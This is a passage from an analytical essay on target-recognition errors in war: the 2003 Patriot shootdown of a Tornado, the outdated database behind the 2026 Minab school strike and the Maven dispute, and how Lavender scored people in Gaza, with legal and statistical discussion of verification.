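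It is also unclear how autonomous the drones are. The manufacturer of the Hornet, one of the drones Ukraine uses for such strikes, declined to comment on its piloting system for Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. President Zelensky said that Ukraine's mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and April 2026, but that could reflect a larger supply of drones as much as better recognition.

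### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

Recognition can fail in the same ways without machine learning. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, reports that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and would have threatened the battery.

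The computer compared each object's flight path and other characteristics with programmed criteria. Engineers had based these criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the target profile was very broad, and the Tornado fitted it once it began its descent. The inquiry board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

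A reply from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had checked the system before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poorer picture of the airspace.

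The operators had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had received little training on false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement, but the board faulted those rules too. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

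Two weak signs together had looked like strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every hostile missile. One aircraft in 10 fits the broad profile at some point, and one in 50 has a silent transponder. If these are independent, two friendly aircraft meet both criteria for every missile that does (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02), so a track that meets both is still more likely to be a friendly aircraft. With a tighter profile that only one aircraft in 100 fits, there would be one friendly aircraft for every five missiles.

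### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious response to distribution shift is to retrain on local data, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images from the relevant setting is still crucial. Such images are scarce, particularly of an enemy's camouflaged vehicles. To work around this, Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add camouflage to their existing photographs. This raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones, but recovered less than half of the drop that camouflage had caused.

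Retraining for one condition can also weaken a model in another. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained one of their better models on civilian drone footage, its score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on images from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on images from the ground. At TNO, van Woerden and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0% by retraining its final layer. But averaged over every level of simulated snow, the original model kept 54% of its clear-weather accuracy and the retrained one kept 36%. Their accuracy in snow was therefore about 30% and 32%, so retraining brought almost no improvement there. A commander who saw only the clear-weather results would overestimate the retrained model's advantage in snow.

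Additional sensors can catch errors that a camera cannot. Reifschneider's check on closing speed flagged 94–95% of simulated direct attacks by boats posing as pleasure craft at 15 to 20 knots, compared with 12% for a check on speed alone, but it also raised false alarms about real pleasure craft. Each sensor also adds equipment that can fail unnoticed, as the Tornado's IFF transponder did. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

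A system can also decline to classify an object when it is uncertain, which engineers call abstention. The simplest version returns "unknown" below a set confidence score and passes the image to an analyst. Where to set the limit depends on the costs. If a wrong identification costs L, a referral costs R, and p is the probability that the system's answer is right, accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. The system should therefore refer the image whenever:

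p < 1 − R ÷ L

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a referral, the system should classify a vehicle only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. That could lead to many referrals. If the system referred 5% of 10,000 vehicles to an analyst and each took one minute to review, the analyst would need more than eight hours.

The rule also depends on the score being a reliable probability, which it often is not under distribution shift. Borne and colleagues had their tracking system ignore position estimates when confidence was low or dropped suddenly. This increased the average time to first failure only from 57.6% to 60.3% of a video's length, and they acknowledge that the method still misses jumps to the wrong object when confidence stays high.

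Shaya therefore proposes a rule based on the angle of the radar image instead of the confidence score. The operator always knows this angle, so the system can compare it with the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate type and refer the case to an analyst when the difference is large. The rule does not require a better network, but it can only detect missing angles for vehicle types already in the library and cannot detect that a type is missing altogether.

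Abstaining also takes time, and the Patriot crew believed they did not have time to wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the crew if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

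## When the record is wrong: outdated databases and the Minab school strike

Recognition errors matter most for targets that move. A building stays in one place, so attackers usually aim at its coordinates and the weapon does not have to recognise anything. A Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, can fly hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that staff entered before launch. It can hit that exact point and still destroy a school, if staff took the coordinates from a database that lists the school as a barracks.

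### What a target record contains

A target database has an entry for each installation that analysts think might matter in a war. The main American one is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Real entries are much longer than the invented one below, but its four fields are enough to explain how an attack can go wrong.

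| Field | Invented entry | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Facility 0417 | Somebody divides the site, but both halves keep one number |
| Category | Naval barracks | The navy has moved out |
| Coordinates | Centre of the main building | A measuring error puts the point on the building next door |
| Date of last review | March 2025 | The reviewer used an image from 2015 |

Planners who want to attack every naval barracks on a stretch of coast can filter the database by category, copy the coordinates and assign a missile to each result. If a record is outdated, a missile can hit a civilian building even when nobody makes a mistake at this stage.

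Records also become false while nobody touches them. If every site has the same chance h of changing its use in any year, the chance that a record is still right after t years is:

P(still right) = (1 − h)^t

If h were 1%, a figure invented for illustration, about 2% of records would be wrong after two years and nearly 10% after ten. An attack on 1,000 targets chosen from ten-year-old records would then include about 96 places that had changed use. Most of these would probably not have become schools. The real rate must also vary a lot between types of site, since a port changes use far less often than a rented office.

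A recent review date doesn't guarantee that an entry is current, because it records only when somebody last checked the entry. An analyst could compare a 2015 record with a 2015 image, find that they agree, and truthfully enter today's date as the review date, even if the site has changed since 2015.

### Belgrade, May 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which was actually about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in July that officers had the agency's correct street address but estimated its position on the map from the numbering of buildings in nearby streets.

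A check against protected places should have caught the error, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and none of the databases the reviewers used gave its new location, so the reviewers found no conflict. One intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the attack went ahead. China did not accept that the bombing was a mistake.

In Belgrade, the CIA had identified a real military target but got its location wrong. At Minab, in southern Iran, the coordinates led to the intended building, but its description was false.

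### A school beside a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which Just Security considers a lawful target. The school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to Air Force Times.

The school had once been part of the same compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show a single site in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found the walls and entrances were apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its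 own website and appeared on Google Maps.

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawks hit the school during lessons. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it, because its munitions were inaccurate, but Iran has no Tomahawks. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the United States had aimed a Tomahawk at the school, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026). That finding rules out a stray missile meant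 for the base.

Counts of the dead differ. The most detailed is the Minab prosecutor's final figure of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. That figure is reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article from a small outlet hostile to the Trump administration. The UN mission gives at least 156, while Torpey reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

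Earlier totals were higher. Bowman and colleagues reported at least 165 civilians killed, and Air Force Times attributes a figure of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, 182 in all. The number 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, and some outlets may have confused the two. None of these accounts explains why the prosecutor's count has 48 fewer children than state media's.

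### Why the record stayed wrong

At least one American analyst had noticed that the site had changed. In 2019 the analyst logged remarks about it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the database staff use to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

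Other people later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). If that is right, the entry may have had a fairly recent review date and looked more reliable than one nobody had opened for years.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the wall, the separate entrance and the playground already existed, so the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake. Someone who opens a file labelled "naval base" may mistake a marked yard for a parade ground, and would need to compare the image with an earlier one to notice that a wall had gone up.

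MIDB itself dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), should automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

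Because so much of the work is manual, analysts have to choose which records to keep current. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The Trump administration then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, so records that had received little attention in peacetime became important.

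### The checks before the strike

Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the platform used to develop targets and came with instructions for staff to verify the information again.

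As far as the published accounts show, these alerts concerned only the age of the intelligence. The 2019 remarks were more specific, but they were in the unconnected tool. A commander could therefore have known that the file was old but not that someone had seen changes at the site.

When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times. It is not publicly known whether anyone did so for Minab, or whether Central Command requested vetting of the intelligence. The command did review its targets before the war, but American doctrine makes vetting optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. The official was describing normal practice, however, and the commanders at Minab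 had reportedly already departed from it by bypassing the warnings.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers would normally have made a final check of the target list 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but military experts did not know whether anyone had asked. A weakness of this safeguard is that the comparison that might reveal a change happens only after a person suspects one.

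The staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm did not see the file. Torpey reports that these teams had shrunk by about 90% across the Pentagon, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's group had gone from ten to one. A team of ten could not have studied 1,000 targets in depth, but it could have quickly searched for schools near each one.

### The dispute over AI

The software came under suspicion almost immediately. The campaign relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System and on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works inside it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target.

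Officials and former officers said people were to blame. Albergotti's sources said a known base would be a deliberate target, taken from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. The military, they said, mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and failed to record public information about the school. According to Futurism, officials also told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation found about software.

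Project Maven did not create the false record, because the school had separated from the base by 2017, the year Maven began. It is harder to establish whether Maven contributed to the record's use in the attack. The evidence is much stronger for some of the main claims than for others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Maven helped rank targets and choose weapons in this campaign | Senior officials |
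| Claude worked inside Maven and summarised documents | Press reports |
| Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | Earlier press reports, relayed by The Decoder |
| Maven recommended the Minab site for the first day | Anonymous officials describing the unpublished inquiry |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records | The same officials |
| Claude chose the school or summarised its file | Inference from Claude's general role |
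| Staff would have found the error if they had worked more slowly | Inference |

The officials' statement about Maven's role in the campaign comes from *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). According to Torpey's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, which contains the most specific claims about Minab, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, labelled it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. None of this establishes that image-recognition software examined the building or that Claude processed its file.

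Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. That is plausible for a system set up to compare satellite images or search the web for schools. But a system that only ranks the entries it receives will rank a false entry along with the rest. It may rank the false entry highly, since a naval headquarters with a fixed location is an attractive target.

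The inquiry appears to have faulted people's trust in the software. According to the officials, some personnel at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to catch old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they thought it would. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The officials' account is hard to reconcile with Cohen's, in which commanders chose to bypass warnings. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the people using another never saw them, but the published reports do not settle this.

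Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. That suggests such a check could have been built before the war if the Pentagon had asked for one. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that militaries rarely ask for such features.

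Critics put more weight on speed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have so little time to examine the intelligence that mistakes are inevitable. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for further confirmation.

Speed is a weaker explanation for this strike than for those later in the campaign. The base was on a list long before the war, and analysts had about nine years to correct the entry after the school was separated from it. Several reviews during those years failed. Staff could also have checked the first day's targets in advance. At one hour per target, 100 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in ten hours. The decision not to check them again was therefore probably about priorities, although software that produced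 a finished list within minutes may have made the work seem done.

Lewis's view fits the evidence better than the simplest version of either side's argument. In his experience, civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can produce this kind of error faster.

### The UN findings and the unpublished inquiry

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports complex and nearby homes in Lamerd, and in the same report it accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to the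 Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

In the passages that Torpey quotes from the report, the mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". The mission held that the United States had acted recklessly by directing the strikes at the school while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It also considered the school "clearly identifiable".

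Even in a court that accepts recklessness as enough for a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show what particular people knew, because a state's failure to connect two databases does not establish any one officer's state of mind. If the reports about the bypassed warnings are right, those warnings would be important evidence, because an officer who dismissed one knew that the file might be wrong. But that officer did not necessarily know that there might be children in the building, and the mission's stronger conclusion may depend on how obvious the school was to anyone who looked.

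The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible, according to Crust News, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. By June, Trump had gone from blaming Iran to saying that nobody had done it on purpose. In a July interview he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might be the cause, but he also suggested, without giving evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated. Denying intent does not rebut the mission's finding that the attackers had been reckless.

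An officer from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's own inquiry and submitted a first version in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a July letter, Democratic senators demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified version by the 20th (U.S. Senate, 2026).

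The same month, Cohen reported that Central Command had never ordered the third stage of the normal damage assessment. Analysts had finished the first two stages, in which they establish what the weapon hit and how badly, within a week. In the third, DIA analysts usually go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called its absence unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". An American official replied that the independent inquiry replaced this stage, and that the delay came from failures going back many years. But the sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and that these interviews could have helped officers still choosing targets in Iran.

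Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor found it still unpublished on 26 November, and it does not appear to have come out since. For now, most of what is known about the failures inside Central Command comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software, the database or their superiors.

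### Keeping records current

One remedy is to give every record an expiry date. After two years, say, an entry could not go on a target list until an analyst had verified it again. This rule would be stricter than the warnings before the Iran war, which commanders could ignore. In the earlier example, where 1% of sites change their use each year, a two-year limit would keep the share of wrong records at about 2% or below, compared with nearly 10% after ten years without one.

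The reviews would take a moderate amount of staff time. A command that reviewed 20,000 records every two years, at two hours each, would need 20,000 hours a year, the work of about 12 full-time analysts. However, the expiry date has to apply to the evidence. Reviewers looked at the Minab building repeatedly, so a rule that merely required a review might have renewed the false record every two years. The rule should require a recent image and a fresh judgement about who uses the building. Even then, a school could move into an empty barracks the week after a review, so a fixed expiry date cannot replace a check just before the attack.

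Linking the databases would deal more directly with the 2019 remarks, because anyone who opened the record for the Minab base would have found them attached. But analysts add many remarks, some of them wrong, and a planner with hundreds of files may not read them all. The link would work better with a rule that any doubt about a building's use suspends its record until someone resolves it. Kaine asked in his letter what formal procedures exist for raising such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards.

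Links between databases can also spread errors, because one agency's false entry could automatically update three other databases and look like four independent confirmations. Each entry would need to show the source and date of its information.

The third proposal, which some targeting experts described to the Los Angeles Times, is for software to check target coordinates against public maps such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This check would probably have flagged the Minab school, because the school was on the map. It needs only a list of coordinates and a search for nearby schools, clinics and similar places, not advanced AI.

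It would produce many false alarms, since military bases often have schools and clinics next to them or inside them. Imagine a list of 1,000 targets, 10 of which are civilian sites. If the map correctly shows 8 of those 10 as civilian, and also shows a civilian place at or near 10% of the 990 real military sites, the software raises 107 alerts, of which 8 are correct. At half an hour per alert, ten analysts could examine them in less than six hours. The other two civilian sites would remain on the list without any alert.

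Public maps are least complete in poor and rural areas, and a government at war may remove places from them or add false ones, for example by marking its headquarters as a kindergarten. So an entry on a map should lead to another look at the building and should not settle its status by itself. The commander would also need a rule about unanswered alerts. If officers can dismiss all 107 alerts to keep to a launch time, the missile will still hit the school even though the software found it.

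## Identifying people from data and behaviour

An analyst can use a recent image to correct the record of a school because the school stays in place. People move house, change phones, and join and leave armed groups, and little of this is visible from the air. Correctly recognising a tank also answers most of the legal question, because a tank is military by nature, whereas recognising a man's face establishes only who he is, not whether he is a lawful target.

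### When an attacker may target a person

Members of a state's armed forces are the simplest case. An enemy may attack them at any time, even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered, are too badly wounded to fight, or serve as medics or chaplains. Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the Protocol does not define direct participation.

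The ICRC's 2009 guidance proposed that an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation in hostilities. First, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. Second, it must cause that harm directly, either in one step or as an integral part of a joint operation. Third, it must be designed to help one side at the other's expense. A farmer who fires a mortar at an army post meets all three conditions. A worker in a shell factory does not meet the second, and a man who shoots a soldier over a private debt does not meet the third.

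The farmer loses protection only during the attack and the journey there and back. Under the guidance, members of armed groups are treated more like soldiers if they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. They are lawful targets at any time until they give up that role. A group's fundraisers, recruiters and cooks remain civilians.

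Several military lawyers, including Michael Schmitt, thought this too narrow. They pointed out that an army's cook is a lawful target, so it seems odd to protect the cook of an armed group that fights the army. In their view, belonging to the group's armed wing is enough to make someone a lawful target. But Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2010 that the idea of a continuous combat function stretched the treaty's words "for such time", and that an attacker might kill somebody who had already stopped fighting.

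| Person | May be attacked under the ICRC guidance? | If membership is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer in no group who fires a mortar one night | During the attack and the journey | The same |
| Full-time fighter asleep at home | At any time | At any time |
| Cook for the armed wing | No | At any time |
| Armed wing's bomb-maker, building up a stock | No | At any time |
| Traffic policeman employed by the group's government | No | No |

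The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian that it treats anyone identified as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, as a lawful target. Software that flagged the cook would be right under this membership view but wrong under the ICRC's rule, so no one can state an error rate for such software without first choosing between the two.

The choice also affects what evidence an attacker needs. A payroll list might prove membership, but proving a combat function requires knowing what the person does, and proving direct participation usually requires seeing the act or having good intelligence about it.

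### Identity, status and location

When fighters wear no uniform, armed forces often have to find them through phones, cameras and informants. An attack on a suspect at home then depends on three inferences:

1. **Identity:** this phone or face belongs to this person.
2. **Status:** this person is a fighter.
3. **Location:** this person is in this place now.

If a fighter gives his old phone to his brother, an army can identify the fighter correctly, locate the phone accurately, and still bomb the brother's house. The error is in assuming that the fighter still has the phone. More evidence that he is a fighter would not correct it, and locating the phone more precisely would make the brother's death more certain.

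The other two inferences can fail just as easily. The phone's owner may be at home, but he may be a paramedic who called fighters every day because he collected the wounded. Or the army may have correctly identified a fighter and his phone, but he may have gone out an hour before the bomb fell, leaving his family inside.

The chances of being right about a person's identity, status and location multiply, as they do for objects. If those chances were 95%, 90% and 90% (invented figures), an army would hit the intended kind of person in about 77% of attacks. A perfect list of fighters would raise the status figure to 100%, but the overall figure only to about 86%.

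The errors can be linked. If software is used to assess a person's status from a phone's records, and the phone has changed hands, the assessment combines data from two people. Using the same phone to confirm that the suspect is at home repeats the mistake of assuming the phone is still with the suspect.

Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed four Israeli digital tools and considers a phone an unreliable proxy for a person, because people in a war zone often change numbers and devices. It also considers neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS accurate enough on its own for a precise attack. Cell-tower data is the less accurate of the two and may narrow a phone's location only to a neighbourhood. GPS can be accurate to a few metres outdoors, but it is less accurate inside a building and is a poor guide to which floor somebody is on.

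Wood and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, an American company that claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media, offered its face-recognition system to Ukraine. The system's reliability there is unclear. Even a very low error rate can produce many false matches when the list of wanted people is long. If a system wrongly matches two faces once in 100,000 comparisons and checks each passer-by against 10,000 wanted men, about one innocent passer-by in ten will match somebody on the list.

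### How Lavender scored people

The best-known attempt to infer from data whether someone belongs to an armed group is Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most public knowledge of it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Staff chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its peak the system flagged 37,000 people out of a population of 2.3 million. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview by the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the inputs included phone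 locations, records of calls and messages, payments, drone and camera footage, and family ties.

Human Rights Watch concludes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers normally train a classifier on examples of both answers. Here they have a list of known militants, and everyone else is simply unlabelled, a group that contains civilians as well as militants nobody has found. The model learns which features make a person likely to be on the list. In a standard version of the method, engineers then correct for the militants who are missing from it:

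P(militant | features) = P(on the list | features) ÷ c

Here c is the share of all militants who are on the list. Suppose people with a certain pattern of calls have a 15% chance of being on the list. If the list contains 20% of all militants, a person with that pattern has a 75% chance of being a militant. If it contains 40%, the chance is about 38%. Measuring c directly would require knowing how many militants are still unidentified. No published account specifies which version of the method Lavender used or how its designers dealt with this problem.

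The formula also assumes that the known militants are a random sample of all militants. That seems unlikely here. A senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and junior operatives were the people Lavender had to find.

The labels had another weakness. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. A model trained on rescue workers' phone records will tend to give other rescue workers high scores.

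Some likely features would also have become less informative once the war began. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". Its examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of militants and 4% of other people change phones frequently. Frequent changes then multiply the odds that somebody is a militant by ten. If bombing and displacement raise those shares to 60% and 50%, the same behaviour multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Software that still used the peacetime weight would give high scores to many people who had changed phones because they lost their old ones.

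### What the sample check measured

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90% accurate. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

The sample was probably large enough. With 300 people, the margin of error would be three to four percentage points either way. What the staff were checking for is much less clear. Abraham describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but also writes that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. If 90 of 100 flagged people had some tie to Hamas, but 15 of them were policemen or clerks, only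 75 would belong to the armed wing.

The check measured precision, and only at the threshold in use at the time. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would normally reduce precision. He also said that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system began to flag police and civil defence personnel.

Multiplying the error rate by the length of the list gives 3,700 people wrongly flagged. That is a rough guide at best, because the 90% accuracy figure may not apply to the whole list and Israel did not attack everyone on it. It would also be a remarkably good result given how few residents belonged to Hamas's armed wing, which Schmitt puts at 30,000 to 40,000 members before the war. The software would have wrongly flagged fewer than two in every 1,000 other residents.

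The published description does not suggest that the check covered identity or location. Before approving a junior suspect, officers also listened to confirm that the person on the phone was a man, because the armed wings have no women. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspect. At that rate, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours of work, while at one hour each they would take 37,000 hours, or about 37 ten-hour days for 100 analysts.

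A voice check can reveal that a fighter has given his phone to his wife, but not that he has given it to his brother or son. The same officer said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. A male voice also does not distinguish a fighter from a male nurse.

Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of suspects' phones and alerted officers when a suspect reached his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further details. Abraham reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the suspect was not inside, because nobody had checked again in real time. One officer described aircraft bombing the marked houses at 5 a.m. If a suspect came home at 10 p.m. and had a 5% chance of leaving each hour, the chance that he was still there at 5 a.m. would be about 70% (0.95⁷).

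### Habsora and the homes of suspects

Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, rather than people. Its inputs include drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements, according to Wood and colleagues. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, says the targets include military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacked to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. No published account gives an error rate or explains how Habsora ranks buildings.

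A suspect's home is an unusual target because its status depends on the person inside. An apartment block does not become a military objective merely because a fighter's name is on the lease. If Lavender wrongly identifies a tenant as a fighter, an attack on his home has no lawful target, even if Habsora matches him to the correct address.

### The Israeli denial and Schmitt's defence

The IDF rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives, and said IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Israeli experts cited in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) say Lavender and Habsora are used at the "very preliminary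 stages" of creating a target.

The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The denial could be literally true if Lavender only stores scores that another program calculates, but Israel would still be scoring people. The claim about independent checks is harder to assess, because officers under pressure may skip a check that a directive requires.

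Schmitt's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024) gives the fullest legal defence of Israel's use of these systems. He acknowledges he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses them and relies partly on the IDF's explanations. As he understands it, an analyst who already suspects someone, perhaps because of an intercepted call about a rocket attack, uses Lavender to retrieve everything Israel has collected on that person. A more senior analyst then reviews the conclusion, and other staff decide whether and how to attack.

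Schmitt argues that the tools, used this way, should reduce mistakes, because people overlook intelligence when there is too much of it. He suggests that failing to use them could, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take feasible precautions. He considers the criticism of the 20-second check incomplete because it addresses only one step in a longer process.

That reply works only if somebody examined the suspect's status at another step. Abraham's sources said nobody had to do this for junior suspects. After the voice check, the remaining question was how many civilians the bomb would kill. Schmitt also writes that staff can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but need far more effort to verify a suspected participant who is not in a firefight. By that standard, a 20-second check would be far too short if it was the only one. He calls reports of analysts accepting the output without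 further assessment "especially troubling". He and the critics disagree less about the law than about what happened in the targeting rooms.

One officer defended the practice, telling Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically". If the list really was 90% correct, a name chosen from it at random would pass Norway's test of more likely than not. But the duty to verify applies to each target, and an average for the list does not show whether a particular man's phone used to belong to somebody else. The officer's argument better supports using the list to decide whom to investigate first.

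Another officer said there was no time to investigate every junior suspect. That may explain the shortcut, but many of these men were at home and not fighting, so Israel could often have waited. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the tools were meant to increase speed more than accuracy.

### What reporting from 2025 and 2026 added

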